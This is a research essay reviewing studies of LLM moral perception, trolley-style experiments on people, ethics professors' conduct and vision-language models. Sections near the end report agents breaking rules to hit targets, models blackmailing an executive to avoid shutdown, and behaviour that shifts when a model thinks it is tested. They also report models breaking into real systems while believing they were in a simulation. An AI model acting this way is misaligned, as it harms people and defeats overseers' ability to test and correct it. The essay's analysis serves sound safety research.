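In 2026, Kilov and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 machine-written vignettes, then did so again after the researchers added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or somebody else's chat history. The researchers measured how similar each model's answers were with and without the added text, using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. This follow-up had no human comparison.

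The average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 depending on the model, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers about two unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not much of what they were about. This is decent evidence that noise alone doesn't prevent current models from picking out what matters, and that the poor results from early 2025 are at least partly out of date.

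It is weaker evidence that the models notice the right things. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model giving the same stock answer every time would get a perfect score. Averaging also hides single omissions. A model might list ten features of a case, nine of which have close counterparts in its answer to the noisy version, scoring 0.86 each. The tenth, that the patient may not mean what she says, is missing from that answer, and its nearest match scores 0.61. The average is still 0.835, even though the model has lost the consideration that should have decided the case.

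The vignettes were also unusually easy to recognise as moral. The researchers wanted clear examples, so they scored the vignettes with a dictionary of moral vocabulary and favoured the highest-scoring ones. The ward record contains hardly any moral vocabulary.

Models may be weakest at raising specific considerations. Zhu and Lazar found that models can reproduce most of the considerations on philosophers' lists, but they also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers made. Across 100 cases, the models made more than twice as many of these unique points. Some were substantial, and the models raised deception and shame far more often. But many were about reasoning in general, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way (597 points from models, 103 from philosophers). The philosophers were more likely to name particular consequences, such as damage to someone's career,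 income or reputation (152 points from philosophers, 85 from models).

Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite 44% of the philosophers' criteria because they were too specific, and the models' average score rose from 71 to 89. They see this as correcting an unfair test, and some criteria did combine several demands. But perceptive readers notice specific things, so the rewriting may also have removed some details that the philosophers noticed and the models missed.

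Listing the same features doesn't guarantee the same verdict, either. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages about things like a foul smell before easy choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant passage, a small Llama model was 30 percentage points less likely to choose the decent option than with no passage. Most of that drop came from having any irrelevant passage, since unpleasant passages lowered the figure by at most 9 points more than neutral ones in any model. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Most of the models tested were very small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, the one large model.

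Someone also has to decide what counts as noise before adding it to a case, and researchers increasingly leave this to a model. GPT-5.4 added the irrelevant details to the 1,000 vignettes, though two experts checked 30 of them and agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter. In *The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) told a model to change one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, and suggested the weather or the time of day. To do this well, the model needs some of the ability the test is meant to measure. But on the ward, the time of day may matter a good deal, because a patient who declines pain relief at seven in the evening may face a long night with fewer staff.

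### Stated and implied considerations

After noticing a relevant detail, a model also has to give it the right weight. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They then spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims family instead of strangers. Each change typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

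On average, the models changed their judgments most when the text spelled out the benefits. The 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas changed theirs least in that case, by 8 points, and most when the victims were family, by 12. With only 20 dilemmas, this order could be partly due to chance. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether it would change its answers where they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals and an older open model on 35%, yet the older model's shifts were closer to people's for two of the three changes.

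Spelling out the benefits adds little that readers couldn't have worked out, since the whole point of killing the leader is to save the hostages. People may have moved less because they had already noticed the benefits and taken them into account, but this is only a guess, because 8 points is well within the models' range. All three versions state the detail that matters, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that detecting such details in an unstructured setting is a different task.

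*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing unstated considerations. It collects German passages in which writers use moral values to support a demand, and 47% of the demands are implicit. For example, someone who writes that women still earn less than men, even though the constitution guarantees equality, is demanding equal pay without saying so.

Five models, each given seven different prompts, judged whether 150 passages contained such an appeal. They missed one 85 times. In 51 of these cases the model failed to recognise the demand, and 43 of the 51 demands were implicit, a much larger share than in the whole collection. Like the ward record, many of the missed passages described a bad situation without calling for any change.

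But 85 misses is few out of more than 5,000 judgments, and many of them may involve the same few passages. False alarms were far more common, at 729. The models often labelled a passage as a moral appeal just because it contained moral words, as with a history passage about the world wars. They labelled 59% of the passages as moralising, compared with 38% for the linguists who knew the project best and under a quarter for student assistants.

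The models were much better at saying what a demand was than at judging whether there was one. Becker and colleagues had human raters score the models' statements of the demands in passages that did moralise, and the average accuracy score was 4.27 out of 5, with no notable difference between explicit and implicit demands. Recognising what a writer wants differs from recognising what a situation calls for, but a model on the ward might similarly miss the patient's reluctance, yet explain it very well once someone asks about it.

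### Asking before answering

The nurse notices that he doesn't know whether the patient means no, and he finds out by asking again. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found only three that tested whether a model can detect that it needs more information. They single out ClarifyDelphi, a system that Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues built in 2023 to ask questions before judging an act. Its training favoured questions whose possible answers would lead to very different verdicts. For instance, if someone has lied to a friend, asking why is usually more useful than asking when.

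Models are good at naming missing information when someone asks them to. In the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, four of the six models beat the public at this on the published cases, and one did on the new cases. But the question indicated that something might be missing. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, models rarely declined to choose between two patients, even when the option to decline was worded "I need more information". This is weak evidence of a fault, because choosing that option wouldn't have got them any.

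Most tests allow only one reply, so the model can't ask the patient anything. A better test would allow questions but penalize each one. Without a penalty, a model could get the highest score by following the ward's checklist, which has staff ask everyone twice. The test would also need to include patients who meant no the first time and resent being asked again, since a good nurse can often tell who they are.

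### Has someone already done the noticing?

A model may do badly on a cluttered story because noticing is hard to learn from text. But tests made of text may hardly measure noticing, since the writer has already picked out what to mention. This is true of Blum's example of the woman on the underground, and even of the observer's record of the ward, which includes an uneaten pudding and a look towards the corridor but leaves out the colour of the curtains and thousands of other things.

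Still, a writer can record a detail without saying what it means. The observer may have recorded the pudding only to be thorough, and a reader has to connect it with the fast pulse and the refusal. Detective stories depend on most readers overlooking a clue that the author has put in plain sight. Text can therefore teach and test the ability to see why a recorded detail matters, and a model gets some practice at this when it learns to predict the end of a detective story. But text can't test the ability to pick the detail out of everything there was to see and hear, because a writer has already done that.

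Some text comes close to having no writer, in that nobody has chosen its contents for their moral interest. Speech-recognition software could produce a transcript of the whole evening, including the football. An LLM that manages someone's email reads the messages themselves, without anyone having marked the ones that raise a moral question. Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing models on this kind of material, without cutting out the snippet in which something important happens. The transcript would still depend on where someone put the microphone, and it would leave out glances.

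Charts and stories record the details somebody picked out, but seldom the full situation they picked them from, so readers get few chances to see how a good nurse notices what matters. It seems that people could write this down but rarely do. Experienced nurses could go through transcripts of whole shifts and mark the moments when they would have acted. The marked transcripts could help with training.

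The same transcripts would make a good test. Researchers could give a model the whole evening, ask only for handover notes for the night staff, and check whether the notes mention that the woman in bed 4 may be in more pain than she admits. They would also need transcripts of evenings when the patient was fine, to detect a model that reports hidden pain in everyone. Nurses who hadn't been there could write notes from the same transcripts. If they also left out her possible pain, the words alone probably weren't enough. If the nurses mentioned it but the model did so only when asked about her pain, the transcript contained enough information, and the model could interpret it but didn't pick it out as important without being prompted.

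## Does the right answer on paper lead to the right act?

Suppose a student nurse reads the transcript of that evening, notices the woman in bed 4, and writes that he would go back and ask her again. He would do well in an exam, but on a real shift, with two alarms going, he might still walk past her bed. Most tests of moral judgment measure only the written answer. A few experiments compare what people write with what they do when they think someone will really get hurt.

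### Five mice and a button

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had students at Ghent University rate how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several in ten written dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory, one at a time, and saw two cages wired to an electric shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students only read about the set-up and said what they would do.

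In the laboratory, 84% of the students pressed the button, while 66% of the readers said they would. Neither the students' ratings of the written dilemmas nor questionnaires about empathy or psychopathic traits detectably predicted who pressed it. But students whose ratings showed more willingness to sacrifice one person for many felt less doubt and discomfort about the choice, and those of them who pressed the button did so faster.

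This result is limited in several ways. Only about 30 students left the five mice to be shocked, so there was little variation to predict. Approving of killing a person is also rather different from shocking a mouse. On average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would come. Colman, Gold and Pulford criticised the study in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, partly because deception can make participants suspicious, although the results were much the same for sceptics and believers.

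The ratings predicted what the 83 readers said they would do. The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no connection, was 2.14 for the readers and 1.35 for the students in the laboratory. But the psychologists Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt compared the two connections directly and found no statistically significant difference, so the results don't establish that written answers predict other written answers but not acts. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept that the original study was too small to settle this.

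In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later and larger study from Bostyn's group, 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a real, painful shock and giving it to a third person instead. Answers to written dilemmas "moderately predict" these choices, according to the paper, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Both descriptions imply some connection, and this study is better evidence than the one with mice.

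After watching the shocks, the participants had to choose again with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Others gave reasons that rarely appear in written dilemmas. One said the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone, while the other two had each other. A writer could add such details to a vignette, but would first have to know that people in the room would care about them.

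### What people do with £20

The trolley problem sets one person's welfare against other people's, but in ordinary life we are more often tempted to benefit ourselves. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and 20 chances to spend up to £1 on protecting another volunteer from an electric shock. The more they spent, the weaker the shock, and spending the full £1 prevented it. The participants had met the other volunteer, who was really working for the researchers, and had felt a mild shock themselves. After each choice, they watched a prerecorded video of the volunteer's hand reacting. At the end, a random draw could multiply their remaining money by up to ten.

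When the shocks were real, participants kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people, who read a short description and said what they would do, said they would keep £1.53 on average. Of 88 people asked to predict the difference, 74% expected people to be kinder when the shocks were real, the opposite of what happened.

The £1.53 is a little misleading because the written version asked people whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The published figures match 24 people giving up all the money and two keeping all of it. People in the real version could compromise by spending, say, 40p each time, and some of the gap may come from this difference in format. Different people also took part in each version, so the experiment can't show how well anyone's answer predicted their own behaviour.

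FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more realistic in steps. A longer written description already moved people's answers closer to what people did for real. In the most realistic version, participants met the other volunteer, felt the sample shock and made all 20 choices, but with imaginary money and imaginary shocks. They kept about as much as people playing for real money. This suggests that the detail of the situation mattered more than the pull of actual money, which FeldmanHall and colleagues emphasise. But only 15 people took part in this version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

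A fuller description brought people's answers closer to what they actually did, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about conduct from text. But it did so by making people say they would behave worse. An LLM that learned only from short written answers would expect people to give up nearly all the money. Most of us would think that a better guide to how people should act, even though it predicts their behavior poorly.

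### Pushing a man off a virtual bridge

In *Virtual Morality* (2016), Francis, Howard and colleagues used virtual reality to stage the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Twenty people stood on a virtual footbridge behind a large man while a trolley approached five others on the track below. They had ten seconds to push the man off with a joystick, which would save the five, or do nothing, and 70% pushed him. Of another 20 people who read about the dilemma, 20% thought pushing was acceptable and 10% said they would do it.

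Patil et al. (2014) gave the same people both versions, on average 102 days apart. They used an ordinary computer screen and dilemmas such as diverting a train, which people find easier to accept than pushing someone. The 34 people analyzed chose to save the larger group 76% of the time on paper and 95% of the time on screen. Of the 19 who read the text first, 11 saved the larger group more often on screen than on paper, compared with four of the 15 who began on screen. Perhaps people who have seen the bodies on the track remember them when they read the text.

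Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers and find a general tendency to save the greater number. The table gives some of the results they collected, as the share of people who favoured sacrificing one person to save more. For the study by Patil and colleagues, it gives the share of choices instead.

| Study | Dilemma | On paper | In virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
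| Patil et al. | Diverting a train and similar cases | 76% | 95% |
| Francis and colleagues, first study | Footbridge | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, second study | Footbridge | 10% | 63% |
| A 2021 study of 107 people | Footbridge | 31% | 43% |

In the 2021 study *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, participants also explained their reasons. Those who read the dilemma more often cited abstract principles and consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law, while those in virtual reality talked more about the people in front of them. But some studies of driving dilemmas found little difference between text and virtual reality.

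Virtual reality makes a situation more vivid, but not real. Participants knew that the man on the bridge was a computer graphic, and people kill characters in video games without becoming killers. In the experiment by Francis and colleagues, a voice also told participants that they could save the five by pushing him, and that if they were going to do it, they should do it now. Participants may have heard this as a suggestion to push.

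The mouse experiment is better evidence on this point, and there too people were more willing to harm one in order to spare several than written answers would suggest. That difference doesn't make the written answers wrong, though a utilitarian would prefer what people did. We also can't correct written answers the same way in every case, because in the Cambridge experiment, people whose own money was at stake did less to prevent harm than other people said they themselves would.

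A single act is also a noisy measure of character. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the evidence on whether dilemma answers predict real conduct "rather mixed", and notes that many of the studies measured both the answer and the behaviour only once. A nurse's exam answer might predict how he acts over a year better than what he does on a single shift.

### Do ethicists behave better?

If reading and arguing about morality improved conduct in general, we might expect people who do both for a living to behave better. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The survey covered eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and staying in touch with one's mother. For some of these, Schwitzgebel and Rust could also check what the professors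 did.

The ethicists didn't behave significantly better than both other groups on any of the eight, although their standards were stricter on some. For example, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors in other departments. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their previous evening meal, almost the same as the 38% for all three groups together.

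Schwitzgebel and Rust also sent professors emails that appeared to come from students. Miller (2013) reported that ethicists were no more likely to answer than other professors, although a large majority of professors said ignoring such emails was morally bad. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that fairly obscure ethics books were more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows who took them.

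Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) discusses a replication by Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner, who surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found that ethicists mostly behaved no better, but ethicists did hold stricter views on eating meat and reported eating less of it.

This is good evidence that ethicists don't behave much better than other academics, but it can't show how reading ethics affected their behavior. Perhaps people who worry about their own conduct are drawn to ethics, and would have behaved worse without it. The comparison groups had also had decades of ordinary moral education, which may have left little for philosophy books to add. Schwitzgebel has suggested another explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as their peers. If so, an ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong will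 conclude that everyone behaves worse than she had thought, and keep eating it as her colleagues do.

### A class that changed what students bought

An experiment can avoid the problem that people choose for themselves whether to study ethics. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read one philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

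The share of the meat group's purchases of at least $4.99 that included meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards, while the charity group's share stayed at 52%. In the meat group, 43% of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. A second measure, using food vouchers, showed no detectable effect, but few students redeemed the vouchers.

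In a follow-up by the same three researchers, meat purchases fell from 51% to 42% of larger transactions among students who took a similar class, and stayed constant in a comparison group. Half of the students who took the class also saw a film with footage from factory farms, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. This suggests that the article and discussion were enough to change their opinions. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante (2023) tested a talk about meat's effects on the climate and health, and found a 5.6 percentage point reduction in meat purchases that showed no sign of fading over three years.

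So argument can change what people do, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the results on ethicists. Both findings could hold if argument works best on a particular habit that is easy to change. A student at a lunch counter can recognise a burger without any moral sensitivity, so she lacks only a reason not to buy it. A nurse who already believes he should relieve pain gains little from an essay arguing for it, because his difficulty is recognising which patients are in pain and making time for them.

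The experiments also don't isolate the effect of reading. The students discussed the article with each other and with a teaching assistant, and some may have worried about what classmates would think if they ate a burger. A better test would compare students who only read the article with students who also discussed it. The students who only read it would be the more relevant group for LLMs, which learn mostly from text without discussing it.

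### When models say one thing and do another

An LLM can do things as well as talk about them. Developers connect it to software so that its output sends an email or changes a file, and then let it work through a task in many steps. They call this kind of system an agent.

Early studies of whether models act on their stated values tested only their answers to questions, not their actions. José Luiz Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long obsolete, one questionnaire about abstract values, such as how much fairness or loyalty matters, and another about how wrong particular acts were. Each model was reasonably consistent within each questionnaire, but its abstract values conflicted with its judgments of the acts. "Hypocrites" is a strong word for this, because a person can value loyalty and forgive a disloyal friend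 without being hypocritical.

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Ruoxi Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired questions about a model's opinions and values with questions about what it would do in a matching situation. The answers often conflicted. But even for the second kind of question, the models chose an option in a written case, like the 83 students who only read about the mice.

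Miles Li and colleagues came closer to testing conduct in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (December 2025). They tested agents running on 12 models in 40 simulated jobs, each with a performance target that gave the agent an incentive to break an ethical, legal or safety rule. The models' violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine were between 30% and 50%. When asked separately to assess what the agents had done, the models often recognised it as unethical.

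This is the clearest evidence that a model can have the right answer available and still do the wrong thing. Learning too little from text can't explain a violation that the model condemns when shown the record. But the researchers designed the jobs to tempt the agents, and no people did the same jobs, so we can't tell whether the models gave in more often than people would. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that all 20 of their participants gave in to some extent. The rates also varied between models, and one model broke the rules only about 1% of the time, which shows that learning from text doesn't inevitably produce this gap.

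In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair, including some that had first written in their reasoning that doing so would be unethical. The scenario left them few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so it doesn't show how they usually behave.

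### Is this really happening?

Readers of a vignette never have to work out whether the situation is real. People who are in the situation themselves sometimes do, as the students with the mice did. AI agents often have to, because developers test them in simulated companies that are meant to look real.

Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. A model's statements may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but a difference that large is a reason to distrust good results from any test that looks like one.

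The opposite mistake is to treat a real situation as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four such incidents. Anthropic's Claude models had been told that they were doing security exercises in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. The models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real, although one did recognise that its target was a real company and wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

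Anthropic also showed pieces of the evidence, one at a time, to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Without the rest of the task, these copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence reasonably well on its own, but did so badly during the task, when concluding that the system was real would have meant giving up. People do this too, which is one reason we ask friends whether we are being unreasonable. Anthropic found that this kind of biased reasoning has become less common in its newer models.

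Situated judgment includes judging whether a situation is real and knowing what to do when you can't tell. A student who is 55% sure that the mice are safe still has a good reason to act as if they aren't, because being wrong would be much worse for the mice than unnecessary caution would be for the student. A model can easily state this principle. Telling the model "this is a simulation" tests whether it applies the principle when given permission not to.

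### Does a system that understands our values act on them?

AI researchers were arguing about the gap between knowing and acting long before they had agents to test. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a machine that grants wishes. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you wish for her to be far from the building's centre. The machine blows up the building and flings her body clear. If you add that she must be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries. Yudkowsky thought that no short list of conditions would be enough, because what you want depends on nearly everything you value.

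Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that LLMs had made part of this problem look much easier. If you describe the explosion to GPT-4 and ask whether it is what you wanted, it will answer no, and it will do about as well as a person on many other cases, without anyone having to write down the conditions. Barnett thought that people now had something close to a usable statement of human values, a program they could question, and that MIRI's researchers should become somewhat more optimistic. He didn't claim that this solved the whole problem, since someone would still have to build an AI that cared about the answers.

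Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They had always expected an advanced AI to understand what people want, and thought the difficulty was getting it to want the same thing. Bensinger had already written an essay called *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013). On this view, GPT-4's good answers are evidence of what the model can predict, but very weak evidence of what a more powerful system would try to do.

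Barnett answered that his argument didn't depend on what the AI knows or wants. In his view, MIRI's older writings had treated even specifying human values, in a form people could inspect and use, as a hard problem. He argued that now that GPT-4 can judge outcomes about as well as a person, developers could use its judgments to check or train another system, whatever GPT-4 cares about.

Barnett seems right that this is real progress, and it would have surprised many people who read about the burning building in 2007. But using a model as a judge is harder than asking it about familiar cases, because a system optimizing for the judge's approval will tend to find the cases the judge gets wrong. GPT-4o-mini, for example, mistakenly approved of the man who found a briefcase and looked for its key. A person answering a survey would seldom think of exploiting that mistake, but a system searching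 thousands of plans for a high score might exploit it.

The experiments with agents give some support to Bensinger's distinction, since models did things that they called unethical. But the same behaviour could come from failing to apply what they know in the middle of a task, so the experiments don't show that the models don't care. The incidents at Anthropic contain evidence for both explanations. Claude Mythos 5 read the evidence better when it wasn't absorbed in the exercise, which suggests that it failed to apply what it could otherwise work out. Its behaviour looked more like not caring enough when the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. It then acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

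Much of people's reluctance to do wrong comes from feelings such as guilt. Anything that plays this role in a language model has to come from training. Training on text prediction rewards the model for correctly predicting what a decent person or a con man would do next, whether or not the model tends to act like either.

These possibilities call for different remedies, and researchers could test which one applies. They could first show a fresh copy of the same model the full record of an agent's wrongdoing. If the copy doesn't identify anything wrong, the model may lack the relevant knowledge, and better text might help. If it does, researchers could run the task again, pause just before the harmful step, and ask the agent what is at stake. If the agent then stops, it probably needed a reminder. If it answers well but carries on, more writing about right and wrong is unlikely to fix the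 problem.

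## Do images supply what words leave out?

Nearly all the models discussed so far received their cases as text, including the agents, which mostly read emails and files. A nurse, by contrast, can see the patient's stiff shoulders. If much of what text lacks is what a bystander would see, vision-language models should do much better, because they can take images of the scene as input.

### How often people say they need the picture

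*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 8,444 pictures of everyday situations with several short descriptions of things someone might do there, 21,977 in all. Three people rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5, and said whether the picture, the words or both had decided their rating. The picture decided the rating for 47% of the actions, both for 35%, and the words alone for 18%.

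More than four in five judgments in Park and colleagues' study depended at least partly on something visible, but that share may not hold for moral life in general, because they chose situations that a picture can show. From a set of written situations, they dropped those that GPT-5.2 classed as abstract, such as feeling proud of an accomplishment, and kept ones like leaving a small child unattended near a swimming pool. A betrayed confidence or an old grudge was unlikely to be included. Image generators drew all the pictures and probably showed the important details more plainly than life does. All the raters were English speakers in the United States or Britain.

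People may also be wrong about what they relied on. The situations already had labels based on the text alone, so Park and colleagues could check how often the new ratings differed from them. The ratings moved up and down about as often for actions where people said they had relied mainly on the words as for those where they said they had relied mainly on the picture. If these reports were accurate, we would expect more changes where people said they had relied on the picture. The earlier labels came from a different project, which could hide a real difference. Still, many people in the trolley studies couldn't say what their judgments depended on, which is another reason to be cautious about such reports.

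### A stranger's bottle of water

One of the actions is "Accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger after feeling overheated". On its own this sounds risky, because somebody could have put something in the bottle. The picture shows a person who is visibly too hot, an older adult who looks concerned, and a public place in daylight. People rated the action as neutral and said they had based their rating on both the words and the picture. Another action for the same picture is pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle, which people judged harmful from the words alone.

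The picture supplies the facts that make the offer look like ordinary kindness, but one sentence was enough to state them, so people could have written them down and didn't. The older adult's concern is the most difficult part to put into words. Someone who sees the face can judge whether the concern looks genuine, but a reader told that the adult "looks concerned" has to trust whoever saw it. As with Blum's woman on the underground, the writer has already done the hardest part, which is interpreting the scene.

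### Two actions, one picture

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the same actions. In the scene with the water bottle, a model should rate accepting the water above pressuring someone to drink it. To test for this, Park and colleagues took pairs of actions for the same picture whose average human ratings differed by at least a point, and checked whether each model rated the same action higher as people did. Depending on the model and the prompt, the models got 53% to 62% of these pairs right, counting a tie as half, while guessing would get 50%. One human rater, compared with the other two, got about 72%.

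Every model scored between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1 on NDCG, a more common measure, but even a poor ranking can score that high when there are only a few items to rank. NDCG compares a whole ranking with the ideal one and gives most weight to the top places. Suppose people rate two actions 4 and 3. The simplest version of NDCG adds the first rating to the second divided by 1.58 (the base-2 logarithm of 3), then divides this total by the total for the ideal order. The right order totals 4 + 3/1.58, or 5.89, and the wrong order totals 3 + 4/1.58, or 5.52. A model that reverses the two actions therefore still scores 5.52/5.89, or 0.94.

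The models also did poorly on other measures. Their ratings were 1.2 to 1.6 points away from people's averages, while rating every action 4 would give an error of only about one point. A score for how well the ratings separated the least acceptable actions from the rest ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, where chance gives 0.5. These results are surprisingly poor, given that much older models matched people closely on short written cases. The test is probably partly responsible, since even a human rater often disagreed with the other two.

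The models' explanations suggest that they relied too little on the pictures. For 54% to 79% of the actions where people said the picture mattered, the explanation relied only on the words or on nothing specific. GPT-4o judged the explanations and agreed with human checkers 71.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 neglected the picture most often by this measure, but it almost never invented visual details.

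Where an explanation seemed to rest on the picture, Park and colleagues replaced the picture with a grey patch and asked the model again. The rating changed by at least a point in 31% to 44% of cases. When they removed the text from cases where the explanation rested on the text, 49% to 66% of ratings changed. They write that removing the image "rarely" shifts the verdict, which is too strong given these figures. But in most cases the model gave much the same rating without the picture it had just cited as its reason. This resembles Haidt's claim that people often make a moral judgment first and find reasons for it afterwards, although nobody gave people the same test.

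### The same dilemma in text and in a picture

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether a model makes the same decision when a dilemma arrives as a picture. Their software, Moral Dilemma Simulation, produced 84,240 samples from 23 basic dilemmas, with scenes drawn in the style of a sandbox video game. Six models faced these dilemmas under three conditions:

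- In the text condition, the model read a short description.
- In the image condition, it received only the picture, with the written dilemma printed inside it.
- In the caption condition, it first described the picture and copied out the printed text, and then decided from its own notes.

One experiment varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1. As the ratio improved, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 in the text condition but stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 in the image condition. The gap between conditions was larger for LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model, which acted with a probability of about 0.1 in the text condition and nearly 1 in the image condition, even when acting sacrificed ten lives to save one.

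This experiment tests whether vision disturbs a judgment the model can otherwise make. It can't show whether vision adds anything that text lacks, because the picture repeats the words. The models could nearly always copy out the printed text correctly, so they hadn't failed to read it. In the caption condition, where they worked from their own notes on the same picture, most weighed the numbers much as they did in the text condition.

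Pictures also weakened the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, which separates Evan's case from Dennis's. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B's odds of acting were about a third lower when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect, but with images they were about 6% higher. When acting would benefit the decision-maker, LLaVA's odds of acting were about 16% lower with text but 58% higher with images.

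With text, the models also strongly preferred saving humans over animals, and less strongly favoured women over men and poor people over rich ones. With images, most of these preferences shrank towards zero. Yang and colleagues treat this as a collapse of values, but it isn't clearly bad for a model to stop favouring women over men.

A further experiment seems to contradict this result. It estimated how much of each model's behaviour depended on the numbers at stake, on who the characters were, and on a general tendency to act or refuse. For the smaller of two Qwen models, the characters' share rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images. Yang and colleagues suggest that with images the model responds to combinations of features, such as a female doctor, rather than to each feature separately. The rise may also occur because the shares add up to 100%, so once a model stops responding to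 the numbers, the characters' share grows even if they matter no more than before.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was steadier than the other models in several experiments, and the larger Qwen model was steadier than the smaller one, so models don't have to be this sensitive to format. Yang and colleagues propose two causes: developers mostly apply safety training to text, and striking visual details may push a model to describe what it sees instead of deliberating. The first has some direct support, since Gemini often refused to answer in the text and caption conditions but hardly ever in the image condition. The second is based on theories of fast and slow thinking in people, and the experiments don't test it directly.

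People's choices also change with the format. Far more people pushed the man off the footbridge in virtual reality than said they would in a written version. A model's answers can therefore differ between text and images without being wrong, but a model whose choices are unaffected by whether they save ten people or one is failing by almost any standard.

### When someone disagrees

A model that understood what was wrong in a picture should rarely change its verdict when given misleading material. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, tested 23 open models on Moralise, a collection of real photographs with expert labels covering 13 moral topics. They added misleading material that left the moral facts of each case unchanged, and 40.3% of verdicts flipped on average. Misleading text flipped about 55% of verdicts, while misleading additions to the picture flipped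 about 19%. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant than smaller ones.

In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their moral verdicts on images when a user disagrees without offering new evidence. They used photographs from Moralise and generated images from MM-MoralBench. Open models changed 33.5% of their verdicts on Moralise and 42.9% on MM-MoralBench, while proprietary models changed 7.3% and 16.4%. GPT-4o changed only 2.5% on Moralise. Most of the open models moved more often from "not morally wrong" to "morally wrong" than the reverse. However, two of the smallest answered "wrong" to nearly everything after the user disagreed, which looks more like a breakdown than flattery.

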